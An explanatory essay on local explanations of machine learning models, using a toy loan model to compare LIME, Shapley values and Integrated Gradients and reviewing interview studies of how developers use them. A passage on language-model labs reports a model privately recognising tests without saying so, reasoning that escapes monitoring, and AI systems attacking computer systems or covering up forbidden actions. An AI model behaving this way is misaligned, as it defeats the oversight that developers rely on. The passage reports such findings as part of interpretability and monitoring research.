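# How developers use local explanations of machine learning models, and why these explanations often fail end users

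## What is a local explanation, and who might want one?

A local explanation describes why a machine learning model gave one output for one input. A machine learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples. A bank might supply records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit those records, and the bank can then use the model to score new applicants. Large models have millions or billions of these numbers, and the people who built one usually cannot tell from them why a given applicant scored badly.

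Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to fill this gap. Its researchers have long wanted, in part, to help the people affected by a model's outputs. But when Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, they found that explanations went mostly to the engineers who build the models.

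### One output or the whole model

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input is a list of features, which for a loan might be income, debt and payment history. The output might be the estimated probability that the borrower will default. A local explanation accounts for f(x) at a single x. A global explanation describes f as a whole, for instance through a small decision tree that imitates a large model over its full range of inputs. The same person can want both. Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that a doctor with a new risk-assessment tool needs an overview while learning to use it, and the reasoning about a particular patient once treatment starts. In practice, local methods dominate. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global one.

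To illustrate the difference, suppose a bank uses a model to estimate default risk from two yes-or-no features, late payments and high debt. An applicant with neither is the reference point, with an estimated risk of 10%. Late payments add 20 percentage points, high debt adds 10, and having both adds another 20 on top of those. The bank refuses a loan if the estimated risk is above 35%.

| Late payments | High debt | Estimated default risk | Decision |
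|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | grant |
| yes | no | 30% | grant |
| no | yes | 20% | grant |
| yes | yes | 60% | refuse |

The table is a complete global explanation, which is practical only because the model is tiny. With thirty yes-or-no features, it would need more than a billion rows. A local explanation covers a single case, such as the applicant in the last row, who has late payments and high debt and whom the bank has turned down at 60%. Bhatt and colleagues list three questions that local methods try to answer about a case like this.

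A feature attribution shows which features mattered most by giving each one a number for its contribution to the output. The applicant's output is 60%, which is 50 points above the reference. Late payments alone account for 20 of those points, and debt alone accounts for 10. The other 20 arise only when both are present, and nothing in the model assigns them to either feature. Splitting them evenly gives 30 points for late payments and 20 for debt. Another defensible method removes one feature at a time and records the drop, which gives 40 points for late payments (60% to 20%) and 30 for debt (60% to 30%). These add up to 70, more than the whole gap, because each includes the shared 20. Both pairs of numbers describe the same model correctly, and someone who sees only "late payments: 40" cannot tell which method produced it.

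A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model would have given a different output. Here there are two. With no late payments the risk would be 20%, and with lower debt it would be 30%. The bank would grant the loan in either case. The attribution ranked late payments first under both conventions, but the applicant can't go back and pay last year's bills on time. They can pay down debt, so it is more useful to tell them about that, even though it ranked lower.

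A local explanation can identify influential training examples, meaning those whose removal or reweighting would noticeably change the output. Here they are probably earlier borrowers who had both problems and then defaulted, because the model must have learned the extra 20 points from some borrowers' records. If there were only a dozen such borrowers, most from one branch in one bad year, the bank would have reason to doubt the 60%.

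Researchers also trace outputs to parts of the model itself, such as single neurons. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these parts, like features and training data, as things an output can be attributed to.

### Three audiences

A developer is anyone who builds, tests or maintains the model. Developers mostly want to find faults in it. In the case of the refused applicant, a developer would ask whether the extra 20 points reflect something real about borrowers or a quirk of the training records.

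A decision-maker, such as a loan officer, fraud analyst or doctor, acts on a model's output and needs to know when to trust it and when to overrule it. Their decision can differ from the output. In an example from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg. An explanation of the recommendation does not account for the doctor's decision to prescribe more.

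The patient in that story and the loan applicant are both affected people, meaning that others make decisions about them. Affected people may want to understand a decision, contest it or change it, and each goal requires different information. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which is an action that would get the person a better decision. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the loan refusal was correct and asks what to do about it, while someone who contests the refusal believes that it was a mistake and that they would have repaid. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the person wants to affect a future decision or challenge a past one.

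Suppose the late payments belong to a different customer with the same name. The applicant could get a loan next year by paying down the debt, but it would be better to have the record corrected. The bank's model would then return 20%, and its rule would grant the loan. A feature attribution could show which record to check, but not that the record is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue more generally that common explanation methods, even combined with a person's sense of what is reasonable, can reveal that a model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, but that this is weak evidence for overturning the decision in that case.

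People who want to understand a decision may have questions that have little to do with features. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 lay people question a researcher about an employment-prediction algorithm or a health wristband for elderly care before deciding whether to adopt it. Participants who saw low risks tended to ask how the system worked, while those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind its deployment. A local explanation that divides 50 points between late payments and debt doesn't address those intentions. The study was small and the systems had not yet judged the participants, so it is better evidence that such questions exist than of how common they are.

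These groups can also have conflicting interests, as a loan officer and a refused applicant do. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that companies have commercial reasons to make explanations useful to decision-makers, who are often their customers, but few reasons to give affected people information that would help them challenge a decision.

Much of the literature nonetheless puts them under one label. Bhatt and colleagues' abstract refers to "end users affected by the model". Later they define the end user as the person who consumes a model's output or makes a decision with it, which describes the loan officer. Then, in a case study of credit risk, they report that decision-makers could see the explanations but end users could not, so the loan officer no longer counts as an end user. A European Central Bank paper, *Desiderata for Explainable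 AI in statistical production systems* (2021), counts as end users all those who "are affected by or make use of" the results. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) puts an insurance company's staff, its director and its clients into a single community of users.

The loose use of "end user" causes confusion. At the same bank, the claim that explanations do not reach end users can be false for loan officers and true for applicants. Similarly, an experiment in which doctors make better decisions with explanations is not evidence that patients benefit from seeing them.

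### Faithful, true and useful

An explanation is faithful when it accurately describes how the model computes its outputs, which takes more than reproducing them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most of them use age and criminal history and have no explicit input for race. But race correlates with both in the data, so an imitation model could match the predictions fairly well using only whether the person is Black. A judge or defendant who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model takes race as an input.

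The purpose of an explanation determines whether a faithful one should describe only the model or also reflect patterns in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality from four features in a US health survey and deliberately left out body mass index. One attribution method gave body mass index zero because the model never used it, while another gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

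They then tested both rankings on practical tasks. Using real loan records, they let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the ranking that was faithful to the model. The other ranking did better in a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response to a drug. A refused applicant needs to know how the bank's particular model behaves, so the attribution that is faithful to that model is more useful to them.

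Neither kind of attribution establishes what causes what. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would remain true even with a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Accuracy is about whether the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness is about whether the explanation matches the model, so neither tests whether the model reaches its answer in the way the outcome comes about. Suppose that losing a job makes people both pay late and default, and that the late payments do no harm of their own. The model could still predict well, and an attribution of 30 points to late payments would still be faithful. Erasing them from the applicant's file would cut the estimate from 60% to 20% without changing the applicant's actual chance of defaulting. Oh and Jin are writing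 about science, where they allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses to test with other evidence, but the same limit applies to a bank's model.

An explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness and depends on the reader. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful but practically worthless if acting on it would require a person to change their age or race. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation that is only approximate may still help a doctor predict how a system will behave, and that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from the process that produced their judgement.

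That defence is fair as long as someone checks whether the reader's decisions improve. Otherwise, an explanation that looks sensible can be mistaken for a helpful one. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns against fitting explanations to human intuition for this reason, and distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The refused applicant could have a fully accurate explanation of how the model reached 60% and still have good reason to think the refusal was wrong.

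### Reading the model directly

All of this concerns post-hoc explanation, in which someone trains a complex model and explains it afterwards. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a model's interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. The four-row loan model is interpretable in this sense, as are short lists of rules and small decision trees.

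In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read wherever possible. She says explanations of a complex model "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. She also argues that readable models often predict as well as complex ones when the data are structured and have meaningful features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

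The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a simplified model that stands in for the whole original model. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, and anyone with access to the loan model can check it by entering the lower debt and seeing whether the model outputs 30%. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change varies from person to person and the method ignores circumstances outside the database.

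The main reply to Rudin is that many current models have no interpretable equivalent. Moshkovitz and colleagues, with Rudin as a co-author, prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that nobody knows how to build one that could replace a large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. This reply is weak for a loan model with twenty well-understood columns, and a bank that chooses an opaque model there ought to show what it gains.

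Recent work has narrowed the gap for language models but not closed it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a built-in layer of concepts that have human-readable labels. The score for each output token splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder that the concepts do not cover. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model can also retrieve training documents that it represents as similar to an output, but its developers do not claim that those documents influenced the output. They also do not claim that a person can understand the entire model.

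## Who uses local explanations inside organisations, and for what?

Researchers have mostly studied how organisations use local explanations by asking the people who build models. Bhatt and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of the question, drew on two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led the first set, about twenty hour-long conversations with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The second set covered about thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. About a third of these people were executives, about half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The interviewers asked them which kinds of explanation their organisations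 used, who saw them and in what setting.

### What data scientists hoped for

The first group described where their work went wrong and whether an explanation might help. Most struggled with debugging. They could see that a model performed badly on certain inputs but not why, and they wanted to know which features to add or drop and where to collect more data. One person had sixty features and suspected that five would work as well. This person also did not know how to divide the credit when one feature affects another, which is the same problem as dividing the 20 shared points in the loan example.

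Several organisations worried about a model's inputs drifting away from its training data after release. One could already measure how far each feature had drifted, and wanted to compare that with how heavily the model relied on the feature. In the loan model, a rise in the share of applicants with high debt would change many decisions, but an alarm about a feature the model ignores would waste the team's time because the shift wouldn't affect any decisions.

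Companies that used models to make decisions about people wanted to explain those decisions to the people affected, partly because of current or expected regulation. One wanted to show customers the reasoning behind its underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer customers who complained. Financial firms also wanted to use explanations in audits, because regulation requires their internal risk and legal teams to review every model the firms deploy. Explanations could help a reviewer judge whether a model's reasoning is sound in particular cases. The firms also wanted to check whether small changes to the inputs cause large jumps in the output, which suggest that the model is unstable.

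Organisations want local explanations for debugging, monitoring and audit, which all take place internally, and for giving customers reasons for decisions. Only this last need involves the people affected by the decisions.

### Who received explanations in practice

The second group could describe explanations already in use, and Bhatt and colleagues tabulated eight examples.

| Field | Model's task | Type of explanation | Recipients | Criterion for judging explanations |
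|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | loan repayment | feature attribution | loan officers | completeness |
| Insurance | risk assessment | feature attribution | risk analysts | completeness |
| Content moderation | malicious reviews | feature attribution | content moderators | completeness |
| Finance | cash distribution | feature attribution | engineers | sensitivity |
| Facial recognition | smile detection | feature attribution | engineers | faithfulness |
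| Content moderation | sentiment analysis | feature attribution | quality-assurance engineers | size of change |
| Healthcare | Medicare access | counterfactual | engineers | size of change |
| Content moderation | object detection | adversarial perturbation | quality-assurance engineers | size of change |

Of the eight deployments in the table, five served engineers, three served domain experts, and none served the people whom the models assess. The table shows only a selection of deployments, so it can't be used to estimate how common engineering use is, but the groups ranked in the same order across the interviews as a whole.

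Engineers mainly used explanations to check models before release. They looked at whether the most important features, the most similar examples and the closest training example from the opposite class made sense. Some executives wanted explanations because their organisation's AI principles called for them, and in some organisations producing them became a formality.

Two organisations came closer to giving explanations to affected people than the table suggests. One, which worked on applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, hoped to tell applicants how to correct errors in their forms. The other supplied explanations of credit decisions to financial institutions, whose customer support staff could use them to tell customers what had gone into a decision. But Bhatt and colleagues report that end users there did not yet see the explanations, so it is unclear how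 much of this information reached customers.

The criteria in the last column are mathematical. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the gap they explain. In the loan example, 30 and 20 pass because they sum to 50, while 40 and 30 fail. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The size of a change is the distance between the original input and one that gets a different output. An organisation could score well on all of these criteria without learning whether its loan officers make fewer bad loans or its engineers find more faults.

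### Why organisations kept explanations inside

Most organisations in the second group said they hoped to explain outputs to end users eventually, but their interviewees gave several reasons for not doing so yet.

Organisations generally used domain experts' judgement to decide whether an explanation was correct, and the explanations often differed from that judgement. Some organisations therefore had a person check explanations before users saw them. Some of the differences came from spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. Interviewees also wanted explanations to identify causes, which the available methods could not do.

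Other obstacles were technical. Finding the training examples that most influenced an output could take too long when a customer was waiting. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions, a formula for estimating that influence, but only one had deployed them. With counterfactual methods, it was hard to find changes that were possible in the real world, and many of these methods returned the nearest training example with the other outcome. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since explanations can leak information about the model or the people in its training data.

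Bhatt and colleagues add that organisations often had no clear way to decide what an explanation was for. They recommend that a company first identify who will read the explanation, then ask those people what they need in order to understand, trust or contest an output, and only then choose a method.

Several of these faults do less harm when the reader is an engineer. If an attribution shows that a smile detector relies on something other than the mouth, an engineer looking for bugs may have found one, whereas a customer who received a similar explanation would have grounds for complaint. An engineer can also wait overnight for a result, discard one that looks odd and try a hundred more cases, while a refused applicant has only one decision to examine and usually no access to the model.

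The technical reasons may be incomplete. Mansi and colleagues' point about commercial incentives applies here, because a company has little to gain from helping people challenge its decisions. An executive is more likely to tell an interviewer that counterfactuals are hard to compute than that the company would prefer fewer appeals, so the interviews can't separate the two motives.

### What later studies found

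Researchers later put similar questions to other groups. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. They found the practitioners through personal contacts and referrals. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in explaining models that process text. Five or six worked at universities (the paper gives both numbers) and the rest in industry.

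Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. They describe the group as researchers and practitioners, but 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey is weaker evidence about companies than the interviews are.

All three studies found heavy use of feature attributions, and two tools, SHAP and LIME, came up repeatedly. SHAP is a family of methods and a software package for estimating Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. In the loan example, the even split gave Shapley values of 30 and 20 points. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. In the survey, 24 of 34 respondents had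 used feature attributions, but they named 16 different techniques. Only three respondents had traced outputs to training data.

Respondents tended to choose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Fewer (29.4%) cited rigorous research behind it. Academic attention has meanwhile moved to other kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. By this count, 77% proposed a new method, but only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, while 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model through higher-level ideas. The researchers answered a sample of 25 questions themselves, and 88% of their answers matched the language model's. The count covers what papers claim to do, which a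 language model can judge more easily than whether they succeed.

The later studies differ from Bhatt and colleagues on what organisations use explanations for. The 34 survey respondents could pick more than one goal: 18 chose debugging, 20 wanted to increase trust and 20 wanted to understand patterns in their data. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Among Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs, often to clients. One data scientist at a consultancy described explanations as a way to reassure clients who were afraid to adopt a model they could not understand.

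In the survey, 21 respondents intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts. This suggests that explanations reach people outside the engineering team more often than the 2020 table implies, though many still go to specialists. Even explanations shared outside the team may not reach the people affected by the model. For example, a developer might show a hospital's managers a chart of important features to win their trust, without any patient receiving an explanation.

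Habiba and colleagues found much the same gap between the audience developers want to reach and the explanations they can offer. Seven of their 14 participants named end users as the audience for explanations, but five of those seven had no standard way of producing them. Data scientists might use LIME or Shapley values for technical and legal colleagues, but the researchers found no equivalent for end users. The term "end user" is loose here too, since one participant who named end users as the audience meant business teams and regulators.

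Ten of the 14 participants found it hard to communicate with people outside the technical team, which was the most common difficulty in the study. One participant, a safety expert in the car industry, thought explaining a model's inner workings would overwhelm users and suggested giving them measures of performance and robustness instead. Those measures might help a decision-maker judge how far to trust a system in general, but a refused applicant would learn nothing from them about the refusal.

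In the survey, 15 of 34 respondents (44.1%) chose an answer option that covered either trouble understanding the results themselves or trouble explaining them to end users. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees reported both problems. Explanations that made sense to them could be unclear to clients. An engineer without medical training could fail to understand an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text, since highlighting the important words is of little use to someone who does not know what they mean.

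The studies seem to disagree about whether explanations work, but their findings can both be true. In Dhaini and colleagues' interviews, 11 of 15 people (73%) considered their methods insufficient for their goals. In the survey, 26 of 34 said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately. An attribution might help an engineer find a fault but fail to persuade the client, and someone with both goals could call it helpful in one study and insufficient in the other.

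It is harder to know whether the survey respondents were right to be pleased, because fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because they matched expectations. That is a poor test, since developers are most likely to miss a fault when an explanation confirms what they already believe. Only four respondents (11.8%) had run a user study. A similar share of conference papers, 11%, claimed to include one, but that count left out research on human-computer interaction, which uses such studies more often.

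Moshkovitz and colleagues separately report on nine people who used only models simple enough to read. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. This fits Rudin's case for interpretable models, but the group is small, and its members may have had problems that simple models handle well.

### How much the interviews can establish

The percentages look more precise than they are. In Dhaini and colleagues' study, 11 of the 15 participants were dissatisfied. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten, and this sample was not random. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and found the fifteenth participant through a referral.

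People who agree to talk about explanations, and organisations that join a body devoted to good practice in AI, probably care about explanations more than others do. This should make explanations look more widely used than they are. Few explanations reached affected people even in these organisations, so other organisations were probably not showing them to customers either.

The interviewers had interests as well. Fiddler Labs stood to gain if data scientists said they needed better explanations, so the four needs warrant some caution. Two of Bhatt's co-authors had helped design the counterfactual method that the Medicare project adapted. Habiba and colleagues had no obvious commercial interest, but they showed participants slides about explainability and software requirements just before the interviews, which could have steered the answers.

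A more serious gap is that the second group in the 2020 study consisted of executives, technical staff and professors, with no loan officers or loan applicants. These interviewees could describe what their own teams built, but some might not have known what a bank's compliance department wrote to refused customers. Their interviews are therefore better evidence of how engineers use explanations than of what everyone else receives.

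The interviews show that engineers use local explanations and are satisfied with them, but do not measure whether even engineers benefit. An engineer can run SHAP before every release without knowing whether it has ever caught a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same faulty models to two groups of developers, only one of which has explanations, and count the faults each group finds.

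### Laboratories that build language models

Most of the models in these studies were much smaller than today's leading language models. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said large language models were too big and complex for their usual methods to be feasible. Some of the laboratories that build such models have developed tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

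*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tool starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

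The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy for a person to understand, so the two copies could settle on wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. They used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The descriptions closely resemble local explanations because each concerns the model's state at one point in one text, but a description alone does not establish why the model gave a particular output.

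The audit resembles the pre-release checks run by Bhatt and colleagues' engineers, since the developer's own staff read the explanations in both cases. But the aims of this work have been changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

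Lindsey gives two reasons why developers need explanations: to monitor models and to investigate incidents. Developers have often monitored language models by reading their outputs and the reasoning they write out before answering, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. The incidents developers need to investigate include AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic publishes some of these investigations, so outsiders do receive some explanations, but these concern notable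 failures and don't explain the answer a particular user received.

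## How do developers check a model with feature attributions?

LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are three of the best-known ways to compute feature attributions. Each compares the model's output for the real input with its outputs for altered inputs. The methods alter the input differently, so they can give different attributions for the same case.

In the loan example, the estimated risk of default is 10% for an applicant with neither late payments nor high debt, 30% with late payments alone and 20% with high debt alone. The refused applicant has both, and the estimated risk is 60%.

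### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any model, including one that a developer can run but not inspect. LIME splits the input into parts a person would recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of an image or the two problems in the loan file. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off at random, runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients are the attribution.

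In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and in practice limits g to a few features.

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose the weight halves with each problem switched off. The best-fitting linear model then gives late payments 33.3 points and debt 23.3. With equal weights for all four inputs, it gives them 30 and 20. If the weight falls so steeply that the input with neither problem hardly counts, the values approach 40 and 30. A linear model cannot represent the extra 20 points that arise only when both problems are present, so σ determines how many of those points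 are included in each coefficient. The developer cannot work out the right σ from the applicant or the bank's model.

With more features, LIME has to sample, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting would make the method fairly robust to sampling noise. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

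There is some evidence that LIME finds the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for each document, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it switches off, such as words or patches of an image. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", switching off patches will not reveal why.

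### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Feature attribution uses it to divide the change in a model's output among the features.

The calculation starts from the reference applicant, who has neither problem, and adds the refused applicant's features one at a time. Late payments raise the estimate from 10% to 30% if added first, a contribution of 20 points, and from 20% to 60% if added after debt, a contribution of 40. Their average contribution is 30 points. Debt contributes 10 points if added first and 30 if added last, an average of 20. The two averages add up to 50 points, the difference between the reference applicant's 10% and the refused applicant's 60%.

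With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (d − s − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S is a coalition, meaning a set of features already present, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i. S contains s features, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features in total, it is always one half.

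*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical argument for this average. It listed three properties that an attribution should have. First, the numbers plus a starting value should add up to the output, which removing one feature at a time does not guarantee. Second, a missing feature should get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, its number should not fall. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

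This is a good argument for dividing the points this way once v(S) is defined, but it doesn't establish how to define v(S). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every coalition, or more than a million values for 20 features. SHAP therefore includes several faster methods. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, but uses weights that recover Shapley values. In the loan example, these weights force the linear model to match the 10% and 60% estimates exactly, and the best fit that does so gives attributions of 30 and 20 percentage points. TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, whose structure allows an exact calculation in reasonable time.

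### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Training a neural network already involves computing gradients, so using them as a starting point for an attribution takes little computation.

Suppose the bank's model also accepts values between 0 and 1 for late payments (L) and debt (D), and calculates the risk as 10 + 20L + 10D + 20LD. For the refused applicant, both features equal 1, and the gradients are 40 for late payments and 30 for debt. For the reference applicant, both features equal 0, and the gradients are 20 and 10. The gradients add up to 70 for the refused applicant and 30 for the reference applicant, but the difference between their risks is 50.

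A gradient can also be badly misleading. If the estimated risk stops rising after three late payments, an applicant with six has a gradient of zero for late payments, even though they raised the estimate a great deal on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

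IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the loan example, the gradients rise steadily along the line, so their averages are the values at the halfway point, 30 and 20. These add up to 50, the difference in output between the baseline and the real input. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to this difference when the calculation is exact. In practice, a developer approximates the integral by adding gradients at 20 to 300 points and can check the result by comparing the attributions' total with the difference in output.

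Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method with certain properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove that the method is unique under four other sets of assumptions.

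The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. For images, developers often use a black picture to represent the absence of any object. But a pixel that is black in the real image matches this baseline, so the formula gives it an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

### What it means to leave a feature out

All three methods have to replace an absent feature with some value. The examples so far have used the values of a reference applicant with neither problem, but the bank could choose a different comparison.

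Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with people whose loans it granted, and half of those people have late payments while none has high debt. The average estimate for this group is 20%, which leaves 40 points to explain. Against someone with neither problem, late payments contribute 30 points and debt contributes 20. Against someone who also pays late, late payments contribute nothing and debt contributes 30. The averages are 15 for late payments and 25 for debt, so debt now ranks first. Only the background distribution, the set of cases that supplies the missing values, has changed. The first comparison suits a developer who wants to compare the applicant with someone with a clean record, and the second suits one who wants to compare the applicant with people who got a loan.

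Correlated features raise a further problem. Suppose the model has a third input, the number of credit cards, but never uses it. In the bank's records, everyone with high debt has many cards, and nobody else does. An attribution method can reset an absent feature to the reference value regardless of what else is known, or it can infer the feature from those that are present. With the second approach, knowing the number of cards reveals the debt. The table uses the original reference applicant and assumes that late payments are unrelated to debt or the number of cards.

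| Features present | Estimate if the rest are reset | Estimate if the rest are inferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% |
| late payments | 30% | 30% |
| debt | 20% | 20% |
| cards | 10% | 20% |
| late payments and debt | 60% | 60% |
| late payments and cards | 30% | 60% |
| debt and cards | 20% | 20% |
| all three | 60% | 60% |

In the middle column, adding the cards never changes the estimate, so their Shapley value is 0. The values for late payments and debt remain 30 and 20.

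In the last column, late payments add 20 points in the two orders where they come first and 40 in the other four, an average of 33.3. Debt adds 10 points in the two orders where it comes first and 30 in the one where it directly follows late payments. In the other three orders, the cards come before debt and already provide the same information, so debt adds nothing, and its average is 8.3. The cards also average 8.3, because they provide the same information as debt. The total is still 50.

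Researchers call the first approach interventional and the second conditional or observational. Chen and colleagues describe the first as true to the model and the second as true to the data. A developer can use the interventional numbers to see which columns the model uses and how resetting each one would change the output. The conditional numbers measure how much learning a fact about the applicant should change the output the developer expects.

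Both approaches have serious drawbacks. Interventional values require running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as high debt with no credit cards. This does no harm here because the bank's model ignores the cards, but a more complicated model could give strange outputs for inputs unlike its training data. Conditional values credit features that the model never uses, and they are hard to estimate when there are many features. Researchers still disagree about which to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites one group that recommends interventional values for nearly every purpose and another that prefers conditional values for managing financial risk.

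Interventional values are usually better for debugging. A second model might use the cards column where the first uses debt. Both models would give the same output for every person in the bank's records, so their conditional values would also be the same. But in the second model's interventional values, the 20 points would go to cards instead of debt. A developer needs to know this if the supplier of the card data is about to change its format. Conditional values are more useful for checking whether a model indirectly relies on something the bank deliberately left out. If the third column recorded a protected characteristic instead of cards, the first model's interventional value of 0 for that column would be correct but falsely reassuring.

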